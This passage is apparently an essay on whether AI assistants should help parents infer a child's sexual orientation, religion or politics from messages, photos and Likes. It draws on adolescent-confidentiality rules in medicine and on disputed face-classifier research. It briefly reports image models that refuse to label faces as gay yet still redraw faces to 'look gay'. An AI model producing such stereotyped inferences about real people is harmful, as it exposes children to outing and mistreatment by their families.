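Religious parents may feel accused when an AI refuses such a request. Public Discourse makes a similar complaint about Elizabeth Bartholet, a Harvard law professor who has warned that some homeschooling parents isolate and indoctrinate their children. Most parents love their children, and a policy designed around the few who would throw out a gay son denies help to the rest. Moschella argues that closer oversight of families might catch a few more cases of abuse, but only by harming countless loving families and eroding the trust that children depend on. Searching a child's messages can also erode that trust.

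Refusing every parent at least treats them all alike. An atheist father who suspects his son of praying gets the same answer as a pastor who suspects his son has stopped, and so does a socialist mother who fears her daughter has become a conservative. Parents' complaints would be harder to answer if the assistant helped some of them and refused others, especially if it held a mother's mention of church against her. It would then share a problem with proposals to license parents. *Parenthood and Procreation*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that those schemes must identify in advance, with enough accuracy, who is likely to be abusive or neglectful.

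### As the child grows up

In nearly all these theories, the parents' claim weakens as the child gets older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that parental rights shrink in strength and scope as children become able to make decisions. An earlier chapter by Galston, also called *Parents, Government, and Children* (2002), says that education must recognise a child's growing capacity for independent judgement. Even Thomas Aquinas, whom Moschella quotes in support of parents, places a son under his father's care "before coming to the use of reason".

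Parents have the strongest claim to know about a child's sensitive traits when the child is young and there is least to find out. A six-year-old has almost no political views, and her parents probably know more about her religion than she does. By the time she has convictions of her own to hide, the claim is already weakening. Many American parents seem to act accordingly. In the Pew survey, they were much less likely to look through the phones of older teenagers than those of 13- and 14-year-olds.

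Defenders can fairly reply that the parents of a fifteen-year-old still have some claim to know, even if it is a weaker one, because they make important decisions for her and she faces dangers that a six-year-old doesn't. This argument supports asking about those dangers more than asking what she believes.

Parents' authority ends when their child reaches adulthood, because the immaturity that justified it has ended. Hall (2011) reports in *Origins and Departures* that John Locke thought children are not born free and equal but are born to become so. Moschella regards the bond between parent and child as permanent, so a mother's concern for her grown son may last all her life, but she no longer has decisions to make for him. A father who pays his daughter's college fees can attach conditions to the money, but that leverage doesn't give him a right to know what she believes.

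### Why employers can't borrow the argument

An employee is an adult who can make her own decisions, and her manager has no general duty to promote her well-being, spiritual or otherwise. Brighouse and Swift observe that people don't have this paternalistic responsibility even towards the adults they love. Someone who treated a spouse that way would be overbearing, and a manager would have less excuse. A company also doesn't need to find out which of its staff are gay or Muslim to protect them from harassment.

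The argument from expressive liberty is slightly stronger for some employers. Galston would let faith communities fill positions of religious authority by norms that ordinary businesses may not legally use. A church could reasonably ask a candidate for the priesthood what he believes, but he would know he was being asked and could withdraw.

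## The case for helping only under conditions

People who take the middle position think an assistant should answer *safety questions*, about whether someone is in danger or is a danger to others, but not *identity questions*, about what someone is or believes. For example, if one mother asks whether an adult stranger is messaging her son and another asks whether her son is gay, the assistant should answer only the first, even if the two upload much the same messages.

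The middle position also allows parents to learn more about a young or immature child than about a mature teenager. It requires the messages to contain signs of a specific danger, not just something that makes a parent uneasy. If they do, the assistant describes the danger and mentions a sensitive trait only if the parent couldn't deal with the danger without knowing it. Doctors who treat teenagers have worked under similar rules for decades.

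### What doctors keep from parents

The American Academy of Pediatrics' *Adolescent Confidentiality and Privacy* lists sexual health, drug use, emotional well-being and risky behaviour among the subjects a teenager can discuss with a doctor in private. The exceptions include abuse and threats to the patient or others. Doctors explain these rules to the family in early adolescence, ideally before the child has much to keep private.

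The case for confidentiality is largely practical. The Royal Australasian College of Physicians' policy *Confidential Health Care for Adolescents and Young People (12–24 years)* cites older surveys in which nearly one in five adolescents had gone without care because their parents might find out. In a randomised trial, *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information* (1997), 562 Californian high school students listened to a recording of a doctor's appointment. Among those whose doctor didn't mention confidentiality, 53% said they would go back, compared with 62% of those promised confidentiality with exceptions and 72% of those promised it unconditionally. The students were answering a questionnaire, not making real visits, but their answers suggest that exceptions make some young people less willing to return and that a limited promise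 is still better than none.

Doctors must sometimes break a young patient's confidentiality. In *0–18 years*, the General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the UK, requires them to disclose what is necessary to protect a young person, or someone else, from death or serious harm. They should normally tell the patient first and keep disclosures "to the minimum necessary". For significant threats to a patient's health that fall short of the gravest, the American Medical Association says doctors should involve parents only if there is no reason to think this would harm the patient. Agostino and Toulany (2023), in *Considerations for privacy and confidentiality in adolescent health care service delivery*, warn that some teenagers face abuse or lose their home after a disclosure.

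Two fictional cases written for doctors resemble the requests parents make of an AI. In the first, from Quigley and Moreno's *Gay Adolescents and Confidentiality* (2010), a mother asks a paediatrician to find out why her 15-year-old son, Richard, has become withdrawn. Richard tells the doctor that he is involved with a boy at school, isn't sure whether he is gay and doesn't want his mother to know. Quigley and Moreno advise the doctor to agree with Richard on what to tell her, and to stay "very general, without misrepresenting the information". The doctor might tell her that she is right about Richard's mood, that he has noticed it too and that many teenagers find a counsellor helpful.

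The second case fits the middle position less well. Varness and Fost (2005), in *Drug Testing in Adolescents*, describe parents who want a drug test for their 15-year-old, Adam, because his grades have fallen, he has new friends and his clothes had a smell that might have been marijuana. Varness and Fost think the doctor should respect Adam's refusal, because he seems competent and in no imminent danger, and because neither result would settle much. Hadland, a paediatrician and addiction specialist, writes in *Why Drug Testing Teens Often Backfires* that such testing should never be secret. By that standard, parents shouldn't secretly run a teenager's messages through an AI either, even to ask a safety question, unless the danger is pressing.

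The comparison with medicine is also imperfect because the doctor's patient is the child, whereas the assistant's user is the parent, and the child has confided nothing to the assistant. But many children do confide in assistants on other occasions. *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), a survey of 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17 by the child-protection charity Thorn, found that 67% had used an AI chatbot, and that 31% of those users had asked one for help with something scary or confusing that had happened to them. Some would presumably stop if they knew that the same product would tell their parents whether they were gay.

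Maturity is also harder for an assistant to judge than for a doctor. Varness and Fost call age a poor proxy for maturity and want doctors to decide case by case, which doctors can do by talking to the patient. An assistant has only the age the parent typed and whatever the messages suggest, so it would probably have to rely on age.

### An adult who may be exploiting a 13-year-old

Suppose a mother uploads her 13-year-old son's messages because he has started hiding his phone. Someone who appears to be a grown man has asked the boy for pictures, offered him money and told him to keep it secret. In another conversation, the boy tells a friend about a crush on a male classmate.

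The GMC's signs of abusive sexual activity include a big difference in age or power, a partner in a position of trust, threats, and payment for sex or silence. None of them concerns sexual orientation. The assistant can therefore leave out the crush and tell the mother that an apparent adult is asking her son for pictures and offering money, and that she should save the messages and contact the police.

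The separation starts to fail when the mother asks who the adult is. The GMC accepts that a doctor may be unable to judge whether a relationship is abusive without knowing the partner's identity, and the police would need it too. Once the mother sees a man's name, she may decide that her son is gay, although a man's interest in a boy is not evidence of the boy's orientation. The assistant could point this out, but it would have to tell every parent in this situation, because telling only some would hint at their child's orientation.

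It fails more badly if the man is threatening to tell the boy's parents that he is gay. The assistant might tell the mother that the man is threatening to reveal something private, and suggest she tell her son that no secret could make her stop supporting him. That would weaken the threat if the boy believes her. If he has good reason not to, a doctor could go to social services instead, whereas the assistant has told only the mother.

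An assistant that refused to read the messages because they touch on sexuality would fail some of the children who most need help. In Thorn's *How LGBTQ+ Youth Are Navigating Exploration and Risks of Sexual Exploitation Online* (2023), LGBTQ+ teenagers were three times as likely as others to report that an adult had tried to befriend and manipulate them online. A third said they would handle an unsafe online situation alone.

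The assistant can also miss the danger. Bihani and Rayz (2025), in *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, found that models they had trained to detect grooming missed it when the predator used indirect or coded language. *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory* (2025) notes that recent work on prevention has relied mainly on chats from sting operations, which differ from real victims' chats. Today's general assistants may well do better than these specialised models, but "I found no signs of this" is still a safer answer than "your son is not in danger". Hadland similarly notes that a teenager who uses fentanyl can test negative on a drug test that detects only natural opioids.

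### Lost faith and talk of self-harm

A 15-year-old girl writes to a friend that she no longer believes in God, can't face another Sunday of pretending and has started cutting herself. Her father, who knows none of this, gives the assistant her messages and asks why she seems so low.

A parent worried about suicide has good reason to look, since *Characterizing Silence* cites a study in which 22% of adolescents with suicidal thoughts had told nobody about them. But in *Seen but not heard*, an interview study of young people referred to mental health services for suicidality, fear that their parents would find out had discouraged them from seeking help or confiding in anyone.

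The assistant can tell him that she has written about hurting herself, that he should talk to her today and that she needs to see a doctor. It needn't mention God. Researchers who study self-harm face similar decisions. According to *Research with adolescents who engage in non-suicidal self-injury*, they usually phone the parents first when a young participant is at imminent risk, and explain that their questionnaires can't predict the future with certainty. If telling the parents might increase the risk of suicide, they contact the participant's therapist or doctor instead, which an assistant talking to the father can't do.

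The separation fails here because her loss of faith is part of what is hurting her. A father who knows only about the cutting might ask the pastor to pray with her or insist that church will do her good. The assistant could prevent some of this with general advice, suggesting that he ask her what feels unbearable now, listen without arguing, and find a clinician with no ties to the family or its church.

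He may still ask for the reason. Richard's doctor would stay general without misleading him, so the assistant shouldn't blame exams. It could say that she has given her friend reasons and that he should hear them from her. That answer tells him there is something to hear, and he can open the messages himself. The middle position would allow the assistant to tell him if her life depended on his knowing, but it is hard to see how an assistant could establish that from her messages alone.

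The young patients in *A Matter of Trust* understood that therapists must break confidentiality when someone is in danger, but they wanted to be told beforehand. The assistant can't warn the daughter, but it can encourage her father to admit that he read her messages, even though he may be tempted to hide it.

### Fear of recruitment into violent extremism

Both the GMC and the AMA recognise serious harm to other people as a reason to disclose confidential information. A parent who fears that a violent movement is recruiting their son can therefore legitimately ask whether anyone is urging him to hurt people, get hold of a weapon or meet in secret, and whether he is talking about doing so. The assistant can look for those things and ignore his views on immigration, the police or a foreign war.

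This is the hardest of the three cases because, before a recruit has made any plans, much of the evidence is his own opinions, whereas in the exploitation case most of it is what the adult does to the child. Someone who is enraged at the government, despises the main parties and has new friends who feel the same could be about to join an armed group or a lawful campaign.

An assistant that waits for talk of violence before warning parents will warn some of them too late, but warning them sooner will often mean reporting their child's politics as a safety concern. Waiting seems the better policy when opinions are the only evidence, though a mother whose son went on to attack someone would be unlikely to agree. Waiting also helps with parents who call any view they detest "extremist", because the assistant would look for the same conduct whatever word they used.

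Even a well-founded warning reveals some of the boy's politics. If a member of a neo-Nazi group has asked him to help with an attack, his parents need to know which group it is, and they will draw conclusions about his views. The middle position allows this because the link with that group is part of the danger, but it wouldn't justify telling them that he opposes abortion.

### When the danger may be invented

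Defenders of refusal object that a parent can falsely claim to fear a predator as easily as they can falsely claim to be supportive. Adam's doctor could at least question his parents and examine him.

The reply is that a parent gains little by inventing a danger. The assistant looks only for danger in the messages, so a father who really wanted to know whether his son is gay might learn only that it found no predator. The earlier threshold of about 2% dangerous requesters also changes, because it assumed that the harm was 50 times the benefit. Rescuing a child from an abuser is a far larger benefit, and an answer that leaves out the trait does less harm. If harm and benefit were equal, the threshold would be 50%.

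This works less well in a long conversation. The father can ask whether the stranger is a man, then where they met, then what they talked about. An assistant would have to withhold details that don't affect what he should do next, and it would sometimes misjudge which details those are. The leaks would also mostly affect children who are in danger, because only their parents would get a detailed warning. For most of those children, though not all, an abuser is probably a worse threat than a parent who finds out.

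### What parents most want to know

Parents have the opposite complaint. When a devout mother fears for her daughter's salvation, the assistant doesn't count the harm she dreads most. The middle position isn't neutral about this, but its defenders can reply that parents of every faith and party recognise death, injury and abuse as harms, whereas only some think it harmful to be gay, an atheist or a socialist. That won't persuade the mother, but it is a reasonable basis for a product that millions of different families use.

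Parents of teenage patients are already subject to a similar rule. Agostino and Toulany report that most seem to see the benefits of confidentiality, though some worry that it encourages risky behaviour or undermines their role as protectors. A Belgian survey, *Late adolescents’ own and assumed parental preferences towards health-care related confidentiality*, asked older teenagers about a doctor who learns that a patient has been drunk or has a sexually transmitted infection. They expected their parents to want to know about both, but preferred the doctor to keep quiet, especially about the infection. The survey didn't include parents, but it suggests teenagers guard their sex lives more closely than some misbehaviour, such as getting drunk.

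Parents could fairly answer that a doctor does more for them than keep quiet. The AMA tells doctors to ask why a young patient doesn't want to involve the parents, correct any misconceptions and offer to help with the conversation. Quigley and Moreno think Richard may be wrong about how his mother would react, and they want his doctor to explore that with him, over months or years if necessary. Richard's mother has to wait, but the doctor is working to bring him closer to telling her. A mother whose AI assistant declines to answer gets no such help from it, because it has never spoken to her son.

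## Can a photograph show sexual orientation or politics?

A child may state their sexual orientation or politics in a message, but an AI assistant can only infer them from a photograph of a face. Researchers have argued about how good such inferences are since 2017, when two at Stanford University reported that software could often tell gay people's faces from straight people's.

### The dating-site study

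Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski used profile photos from a US dating website for their 2018 paper, *Deep Neural Networks Are More Accurate Than Humans*. According to the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, they began with 130,741 public photos and kept those showing a single face, large and clear enough to analyse. They ended up with 35,326 photos of 14,776 people, all white American adults, with equal numbers of gay and straight people and of men and women.

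They ran every photo through VGG-Face, a neural network that other researchers had trained on pictures of celebrities to recognise the same person in different photos. VGG-Face converts a face into 4,096 numbers, which people generally can't interpret. Wang and Kosinski condensed these into 500 and used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to work out how much weight to give each number when estimating the probability that someone is gay. They used 20-fold cross-validation so that they never tested the model on data they had fitted it to, which meant dividing the data into 20 parts, fitting the model to 19, scoring the remaining part, and repeating this until they had scored every part.

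With one photo per person, the AUC was 0.81 for men and 0.71 for women. With five photos per person, it rose to 0.91 and 0.83. Human judges shown photos from the same collection scored 0.61 for men and 0.54 for women.

The figure of 0.91 means that when the model compared a gay man with a straight man, it ranked the gay man higher 91% of the time. It is not the share of men the model classifies correctly. In the researchers' simulation of 1,000 men, 53 of the 100 men the model ranked most likely to be gay were straight.

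### The hormone theory and the protests

Wang and Kosinski also averaged the faces that the model rated most likely to be gay or straight. The average gay man's face had a narrower jaw, a longer nose and a larger forehead than the average straight man's, while the average lesbian's had a larger jaw and a smaller forehead than the average straight woman's. This fitted *prenatal hormone theory*, which attributes homosexuality to unusually low levels of androgens (male hormones) in the womb for boys and unusually high levels for girls. Androgens also shape the face, so the theory predicts slightly feminine faces in gay men and slightly masculine ones in lesbians. The outline of the face alone gave an AUC of 0.75 for men and 0.63 for women. Wang and Kosinski argued that grooming was unlikely to explain this, because the outline of a face is hard to change.

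People on a dating site might choose photos that signal their sexual orientation, so the researchers also tested the model on Facebook photos and reported similar accuracy. But the Facebook photos were all of gay men, and the photos of straight people used for comparison still came from the dating site. Any general difference between the two sites' photos could therefore have affected the result.

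In *Author Note*, last updated in March 2022, Kosinski and Wang say they were "terrified" by their results and published them as a warning. They had used only widely available tools, and they thought gay people deserved to know what companies and governments could already do. They also say the study was never meant to test prenatal hormone theory, yet they call the results' consistency with that theory perhaps the most important reason to conclude that the model responds to real facial features. Anyone who doubts the theory therefore has less reason to trust their account of what the model detects.

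Two American gay rights organisations, the Human Rights Campaign and GLAAD, jointly called the research "junk science". The *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, which had already accepted the paper, put it under ethical review but published it the following year. The critics thought the research was both wrong and dangerous. It could be both, since a father who believes a worthless test can still throw his son out.

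### Makeup, beards and the height of the camera

In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell looked at the same averaged faces and noticed other differences. The straight woman seemed to be wearing eyeshadow and the lesbian didn't, and the gay man had glasses. Todorov is a psychologist who studies how people judge faces, and the other two worked on machine learning at Google. The three suspected that the model was detecting how people present themselves, so they asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance, habits and orientation.

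The answers matched the averaged faces well. Straight women wore more makeup than lesbians. Gay men and women wore glasses more often than straight people, and liked how they looked in them more. Among men under 31, those attracted only to women were 75% more likely to have a beard, moustache or goatee than those attracted to men. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that gay men's sparser facial hair might come from low androgen levels before birth, but in the survey, men in their forties who were attracted to men had as much facial hair as other men, a pattern that fashion explains more easily than hormones do. Wang and Kosinski had also proposed testosterone as a reason for straight men's darker skin, but the survey found that straight men were more likely to work outdoors.

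Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then tried to match the model's performance without photos. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, their simplest rule picked the woman who didn't wear eyeshadow as the lesbian, and tossed a coin if both or neither wore it. This was right 63% of the time. Adding six more questions, about such things as lipstick, long hair and outdoor work, raised this to 70%, almost the same as the model's 71% from one photo. They give no such figure for men, so the model's 81% for men is harder to explain this way.

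They proposed that camera angle could explain the remaining difference, in the outline of the face. A selfie taken from slightly below enlarges the chin and shrinks the forehead, and one taken from above does the opposite. If straight men tend to hold the phone low and straight women hold it high, while gay people hold it level, the averaged faces will differ much as Wang and Kosinski found, even if the real faces don't. The critics inferred these habits partly from how visible the nostrils were in the averaged faces, which is an ingenious method but doesn't measure the camera angles directly.

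Kosinski and Wang reply that VGG-Face was a safeguard against such effects, because a network that recognises people across many photos has to rely on features that stay the same. This is only partly true, because the numbers that VGG-Face produces evidently still contain a good deal about how someone posed. Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand, used them to tell happy expressions from neutral ones and was right 92% of the time. He could also pick out every face that was turned to the right in a set of 576 images.

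Psychologists had already had a similar argument about human judges. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite research in which people did no better than chance when researchers controlled the lighting, pose and makeup. Rule, Johnson and Freeman (2016), in *Evidence for the Absence of Stimulus Quality Differences*, disputed that photo quality explained the better-than-chance results in other studies. For parents, the most relevant result may be a small one from an early study of Facebook photos. People identified gay men with about 58% accuracy from pictures the men had posted themselves, but only 52% from pictures their friends had posted.

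### Repeating the test with blurred faces

*A Replication Study*, Leuner's 2018 master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, repeated the work with 20,910 new photos from dating sites in many countries. The AUC was 0.68 for men and 0.77 for women, whereas the original model did better with men. Leuner suggests this reversal may be because the sample included some straight transgender women, whose photos might have been easier for the model to separate from those of lesbians.

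Leuner also tested the rival explanations, with mixed results. The AUC for men barely changed when equal numbers of gay and straight men had facial hair, or when equal numbers wore glasses, so neither alone explains the result. Head angle was only weakly related to orientation, but Leuner had already discarded photos taken from steep angles, where the selfie effect would be largest. Leuner also tried the models on two portraits of each of the survey's three authors, who had changed their glasses, makeup or facial hair and the height of the camera between pictures. Each model gave both pictures of a person the same label, but there were only six pictures.

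One test used photos shrunk to five by five pixels, which left each face as 25 blocks of colour. A model fitted to these blocks scored 0.63 for men and 0.72 for women, about the same as a model that used measurements of the eyes, nose, mouth and outline of the face. Shrinking the photos to one pixel lowered the scores almost to chance.

| What the prediction used | Men (AUC) | Women (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
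| Wang and Kosinski, one photo | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Wang and Kosinski, five photos | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Human judges in the same study | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| Seven survey questions, no photo | not given | 0.70 |
| Leuner, one photo | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Leuner, measurements of the face only | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| Leuner, 25 blocks of colour | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Leuner doesn't know why 25 blocks of colour should reveal anything. Makeup, professional lighting or the way different websites compress pictures might explain it. The last possibility seems especially serious because Leuner took all the photos of straight people from one general dating site, while over 90% of the photos initially collected of gay men and of lesbians came from two other sites that catered only to them. A model could therefore have scored well partly by detecting which website a photo came from. Compression can't easily explain why measurements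 of the face also worked. But Leuner didn't control for race or country, and if the sites attracted people of different backgrounds, average face shapes would differ too.

The two studies' results also differ on which parts of the face matter. The outline of the face was at least as informative as any other part in Wang and Kosinski's results, but among the least informative in Leuner's, where the eyes were the most informative. If hormones before birth were the main cause, one would expect the same features to stand out in both studies.

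Dawei Wang (2022) went further in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, covering more and more of each photo until only a thin border of background was left. A model could still classify people's orientation from the border better than chance. It could also do so from three numbers giving the brightness of the red, green and blue in a blurred photo. Gay men had uploaded brighter pictures than straight men. These results show that a model can find a signal without a face, but not how much of the original accuracy came from such cues, since a result can beat chance by very little.

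Kosinski and Wang list both studies as successful replications. That is fair if the claim is that dating-site photos carry information about orientation, but both studies make it less likely that the information is mainly in the shape of the face. Kosinski and Wang also argue that the source of the information makes little difference to privacy, because people choose their hairstyles and clothes without realising what they reveal. This is a good point about people with public dating profiles, but the source matters a great deal for other kinds of photo, because lighting and background change between pictures of the same person, unlike the shape of the jaw.

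### A challenge to the original data

In *Gaydar and the fallacy of decontextualized measurement* (2018), the statistician Andrew Gelman, with Greggor Mattson and Dan Simpson, argues that recognising someone's orientation is a social matter, and that researchers who try to isolate it in a laboratory remove much of what they set out to study. A gay man may dress so that other gay men notice and his colleagues don't, so how visible his orientation is depends on who is looking and what he wants them to see. They also criticise such studies for using only two categories, gay and straight, and suggest that a classifier should be able to report uncertainty.

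Gelman's blog post *Gayface Data Replicability Problems* (December 2024) describes a more damaging complaint, based on a reanalysis by an anonymous psychologist and a collaborator. They examined a step in which Wang and Kosinski had randomly removed some people to balance the groups by age and size. They shuffled the released data and repeated this step five million times. They always got between 3,994 and 4,110 gay men, but the paper reports 3,947. The gap was wider for lesbians, with at least 3,760 in every repetition and 3,441 in the paper. The critics concluded that someone must have put the data in order by hand. Gelman wasn't sure that this was the only explanation, but he agreed that the dataset didn't seem to have been put together quite as the paper described.

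They then shuffled a later version of the data once and ran the original analysis on it. Every AUC was below 0.57, which is close to guessing.

If that result is right, little remains of the original finding, but there are good reasons to be cautious. The critics are anonymous, so nobody can question them about their methods. Gelman thought they seemed very careful, but says he neither examined the raw data nor ran their code. The released data also differ from the data in the paper. To protect people's identities, Wang and Kosinski added random noise to the ages and face measurements, reordered the measurements and left out some variables. Noise lowers accuracy, but they said the small amount they added should change the results only minimally, which wouldn't explain a fall from 0.81 to below 0.57. A mistake in the reanalysis could also produce a figure near 0.5, for example if the shuffling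 had separated some faces from their labels.

Kosinski and Wang don't appear to have responded publicly to the reanalysis, and their Author Note predates it. Until a named researcher checks the code, the exact figures of 0.81 and 0.91 deserve less confidence than they usually get. The broader claim that dating-site photos contain some signal is safer, because the two later studies support it with independently collected data.

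### Politics in a million profile pictures

Kosinski next applied much the same method to politics in *Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (2021), using profile pictures of 1,085,795 people from Facebook and a dating site in the United States, Canada and the UK. The AUC for telling liberals from conservatives was 0.72 among American dating-site users and 0.73 on Facebook. People who try the same task are right about 55% of the time.

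Some of this accuracy comes from age, sex and ethnicity. Older white men in the United States, for example, are more likely to be conservative. When Kosinski compared only people who matched on all three, accuracy fell by a few points, to between 65% and 71%. Predictions based on head position, expression, glasses and facial hair together were only 59% accurate. Even so, he accepts that a fuller set of such changeable features might explain the whole result.

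The test was also easier than the question a parent would ask. Kosinski left out about half of the dating-site users, including those who called themselves centrists or said they didn't know. He kept only the Facebook users whose stated political label matched their answers to two questions about how they voted. Many teenagers would probably be among the people he left out.

*Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs* (Rasmussen, Ludeke and Klemmensen, 2023) shows how easily a model can use something other than the face. The researchers trained a network to tell left-wing from right-wing candidates in Danish local elections. They first turned the photos black and white because Danish parties use red and blue. Mapping which parts of each picture affected the result showed that the network was relying partly on men's shirt collars. They cropped the photos again, and the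 final accuracy was 61% for both sexes. The network's predictions were also related to whether a candidate was smiling, which can change from one photo to the next.

Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang made the most careful attempt to remove such clues a year later, in *Facial Recognition Technology and Human Raters Can Predict Political Orientation From Images* (2024). They photographed 591 people at a private American university. Everyone wore the same black T-shirt, took off their jewellery and makeup, shaved if necessary, pulled back their hair and looked straight at the camera with a neutral expression. After allowing for age, sex and ethnicity, the model's predictions still had a correlation of 0.22 with people's political views, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

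A correlation of 0.22 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.63, well below the 0.72 from ordinary profile pictures. The result is probably not a fluke, because the same model also did slightly better than chance with photos of 3,401 politicians, with a correlation of 0.13. But it is a very weak guide to any one person's views, since the model's typical error was only 2.4% smaller than the error from assuming that everybody had average views.

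The paper's title says that human raters can do this too, but that needs some qualification. One person's rating had a correlation of 0.02 with the truth, which is no better than guessing. The 0.21 in the paper's summary comes from averaging 11 people's ratings of each face, for the 145 faces that had that many. That was the highest correlation for any group size tested. With 13 raters, on just 59 faces, it was back to 0.02.

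Kosinski and colleagues compare the correlation of 0.22 with the accuracy of job interviews and say that it can't establish what one person believes. They worry more about large populations, where even crude guesses can make political advertising more effective. Such advertising can work despite millions of wrong guesses, but a parent who asks about a daughter needs a correct answer about her.

### Assistants that look at the whole picture

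Unlike these classifiers, the assistants a parent is likely to use are vision-language models, which take both pictures and text and can describe the room, the clothes and the poster on the wall as well as the face. *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025) tested a system of such models on 2,510 everyday images belonging to 251 people. The system could build profiles that included personality and social class as well as age and location, even when no single picture revealed much. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), which used invented social media accounts, success depended heavily on the attribute. The best model scored 78 for occupation, but no model reached 6 for income.

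An assistant could use context in the same way for sensitive traits. A teenager's photo album might contain a Pride march, a campaign badge or the same boy in every other picture. These could be much better evidence than the shape of a jaw, but like a visit to a gay forum, they can have other explanations. People go to marches with friends and wear badges as a joke. Photos may be most misleading about religion. None of the face studies tried to classify belief, and a doubting child in a devout family would often give up visible signs such as a headscarf or a cross last.

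An assistant that sees only a face has little to use except stereotypes. In *Physiognomy Revisited*, Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh (2026) gave 1,002 AI-generated faces to two image models, one from Google and one from OpenAI, neither of which was among its company's newest. Both models consistently refused to say whether a person in a photo was gay. But they usually redrew a face to "look gay" or "look straight" when asked, even when told not to add flags or symbols. A separate classifier could tell the two sets of redrawn faces apart 83% to 88% of the time.

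Datta and colleagues then asked the models to describe the people in the redrawn pictures as characters in a novel, without mentioning how they had made the pictures. Jobs in fashion and theatre were more common for the "gay" faces, and football was more common for the "straight" ones. The experiment suggests that if a model agreed to answer a parent, it would give roughly the clichés behind the 2011 app "Is My Son Gay?". It can't show how accurate the models would be with real faces, because none of the people in the pictures exist.

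### A snapshot of a 15-year-old

The sexual-orientation studies used photos that adults had chosen themselves, mostly to attract a partner, and nearly all of those adults were open enough about their orientation to state it in a profile. None of the studies used a picture like one a mother might upload of her 15-year-old son, which she took at a birthday party.

The boy's photo lacks most of what may have made those pictures informative. His mother chose when to take it and may have told him to smile. The brightness and background depend on her kitchen, and she may have bought the shirt he is wearing. If he is gay and hiding it from her, he has a reason, unlike a man on a dating site, to avoid any style she would recognise as gay. The drop from 58% to 52% when friends posted the pictures also suggests that photos are less informative when the person in them didn't choose them, although it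 comes from human judges looking at adults.

If prenatal hormones did noticeably shape gay people's faces, a snapshot would show some sign of it. But nobody has tested this in teenagers, whose jaws and noses are still growing, and the disagreement over which features matter makes it doubtful that a model fitted to adults would work on them. A classifier would probably do only slightly better than chance with a teenager's photo, if it did better at all. An assistant would have no scientific basis for telling the mother that her son was or wasn't gay.

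His own selfies are closer to the photos in the studies and might contain more of a signal, particularly if he posts them for friends who know his orientation. But he might equally be copying a singer he likes. The studies excluded bisexual people or people looking for partners of both sexes, so they provide no evidence about a boy who is attracted to girls and boys, or who hasn't worked out what he feels.

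The evidence on politics is a little better, because at least one study used plain faces under controlled conditions, with careful lighting and neutral expressions. But its participants had a median age of 22 and leaned strongly liberal, and even under those conditions their faces predicted their politics only weakly. A snapshot of a 15-year-old at a party would presumably reveal less, and a 15-year-old may not have settled political views.

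## What messages, likes and browsing reveal

A mother can usually give an assistant her son's messages, the accounts he follows and the websites he visits. These are likely to be better evidence of his sexual orientation, religion or politics than a photograph of his face, because people who share one of these traits often also have similar friends, tastes and ways of writing.

Friends resemble each other partly because people choose companions like themselves, and partly because they meet at schools, churches and clubs that already attract similar people. Tastes cluster for related reasons. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* mentions choosing a pickup truck or an electric car, and brewed tea or a latte, as preferences that can go with a private characteristic. Some of these links may have started by chance. If a band's first fans happen to be left-wing, they will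 mostly play its songs to left-wing friends. Vocabulary can spread similarly. People who often argue about politics also use some of its phrases in conversations about films or health.

Each clue is weak, so a classifier combines many of them, as the face classifiers did. Researchers don't have to train a language model on labelled examples first, because the text it learned from already links bands, cars and turns of phrase with groups of people, though some of those links are only stereotypes.

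### Friends and Likes

Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, tried to predict sexual orientation from friendships in a project they called "Gaydar". They did it for a class on internet law and ethics, Marcus (2009) reports in *‘Too much information’*. They analysed 4,080 Facebook profiles from the MIT network. According to FlowingData, gay men had around seven times as many gay friends as straight men did, and the share of a user's friends who identified as gay men was a strong predictor of the user's own orientation.

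The students couldn't check all their predictions. Discover's *Computer Program Can "Out" Gay Facebook Users* repeats a Boston Globe report that the program seemed quite accurate for men, judging by what the students knew from outside Facebook. The program also relied on counting a user's openly gay friends, so it would have almost no evidence about a 15-year-old at a school where nobody has come out.

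In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) studied the Facebook Likes of 58,466 American volunteers. The volunteers had Liked 55,814 different things, including bands, brands and jokes. The researchers condensed these into 100 broad patterns of taste, or 30 when predicting sexual orientation, and used logistic regression to predict each trait from the patterns.

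The AUC was 0.88 for telling gay men from straight men, 0.75 for lesbians from straight women, 0.85 for Democrats from Republicans, and 0.82 for Christians from Muslims. As in the face studies, the AUC is not the share of people the model would label correctly.

Liking the musical *Wicked* or Mac Cosmetics suggested that a man was gay, while liking the Wu-Tang Clan or a page called "Being Confused After Waking Up From Naps" suggested that he was straight. Fewer than 5% of the gay users were connected with explicitly gay groups, so the model relied mostly on popular pages that were only weakly informative, such as Britney Spears's. A boy who avoided gay pages might therefore still leave a recognisable pattern. Many of the clues resemble the clichés in the app "Is My Son Gay?", but Kosinski and colleagues measured how well each one predicted sexuality, which the app's makers hadn't done.

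"Private Traits and Attributes Are Predictable from Digital Records of Human Behavior", a 2013 study of Facebook Likes, suggests that browsing histories, search queries and purchases would reveal much the same things as Likes. That is plausible, and the paper cites earlier studies that predicted age, gender and even personality from browsing logs. But its own tests cover only Likes, so its figures don't show how accurately anyone could infer a teenager's sexual orientation or religion from a list of visited websites.

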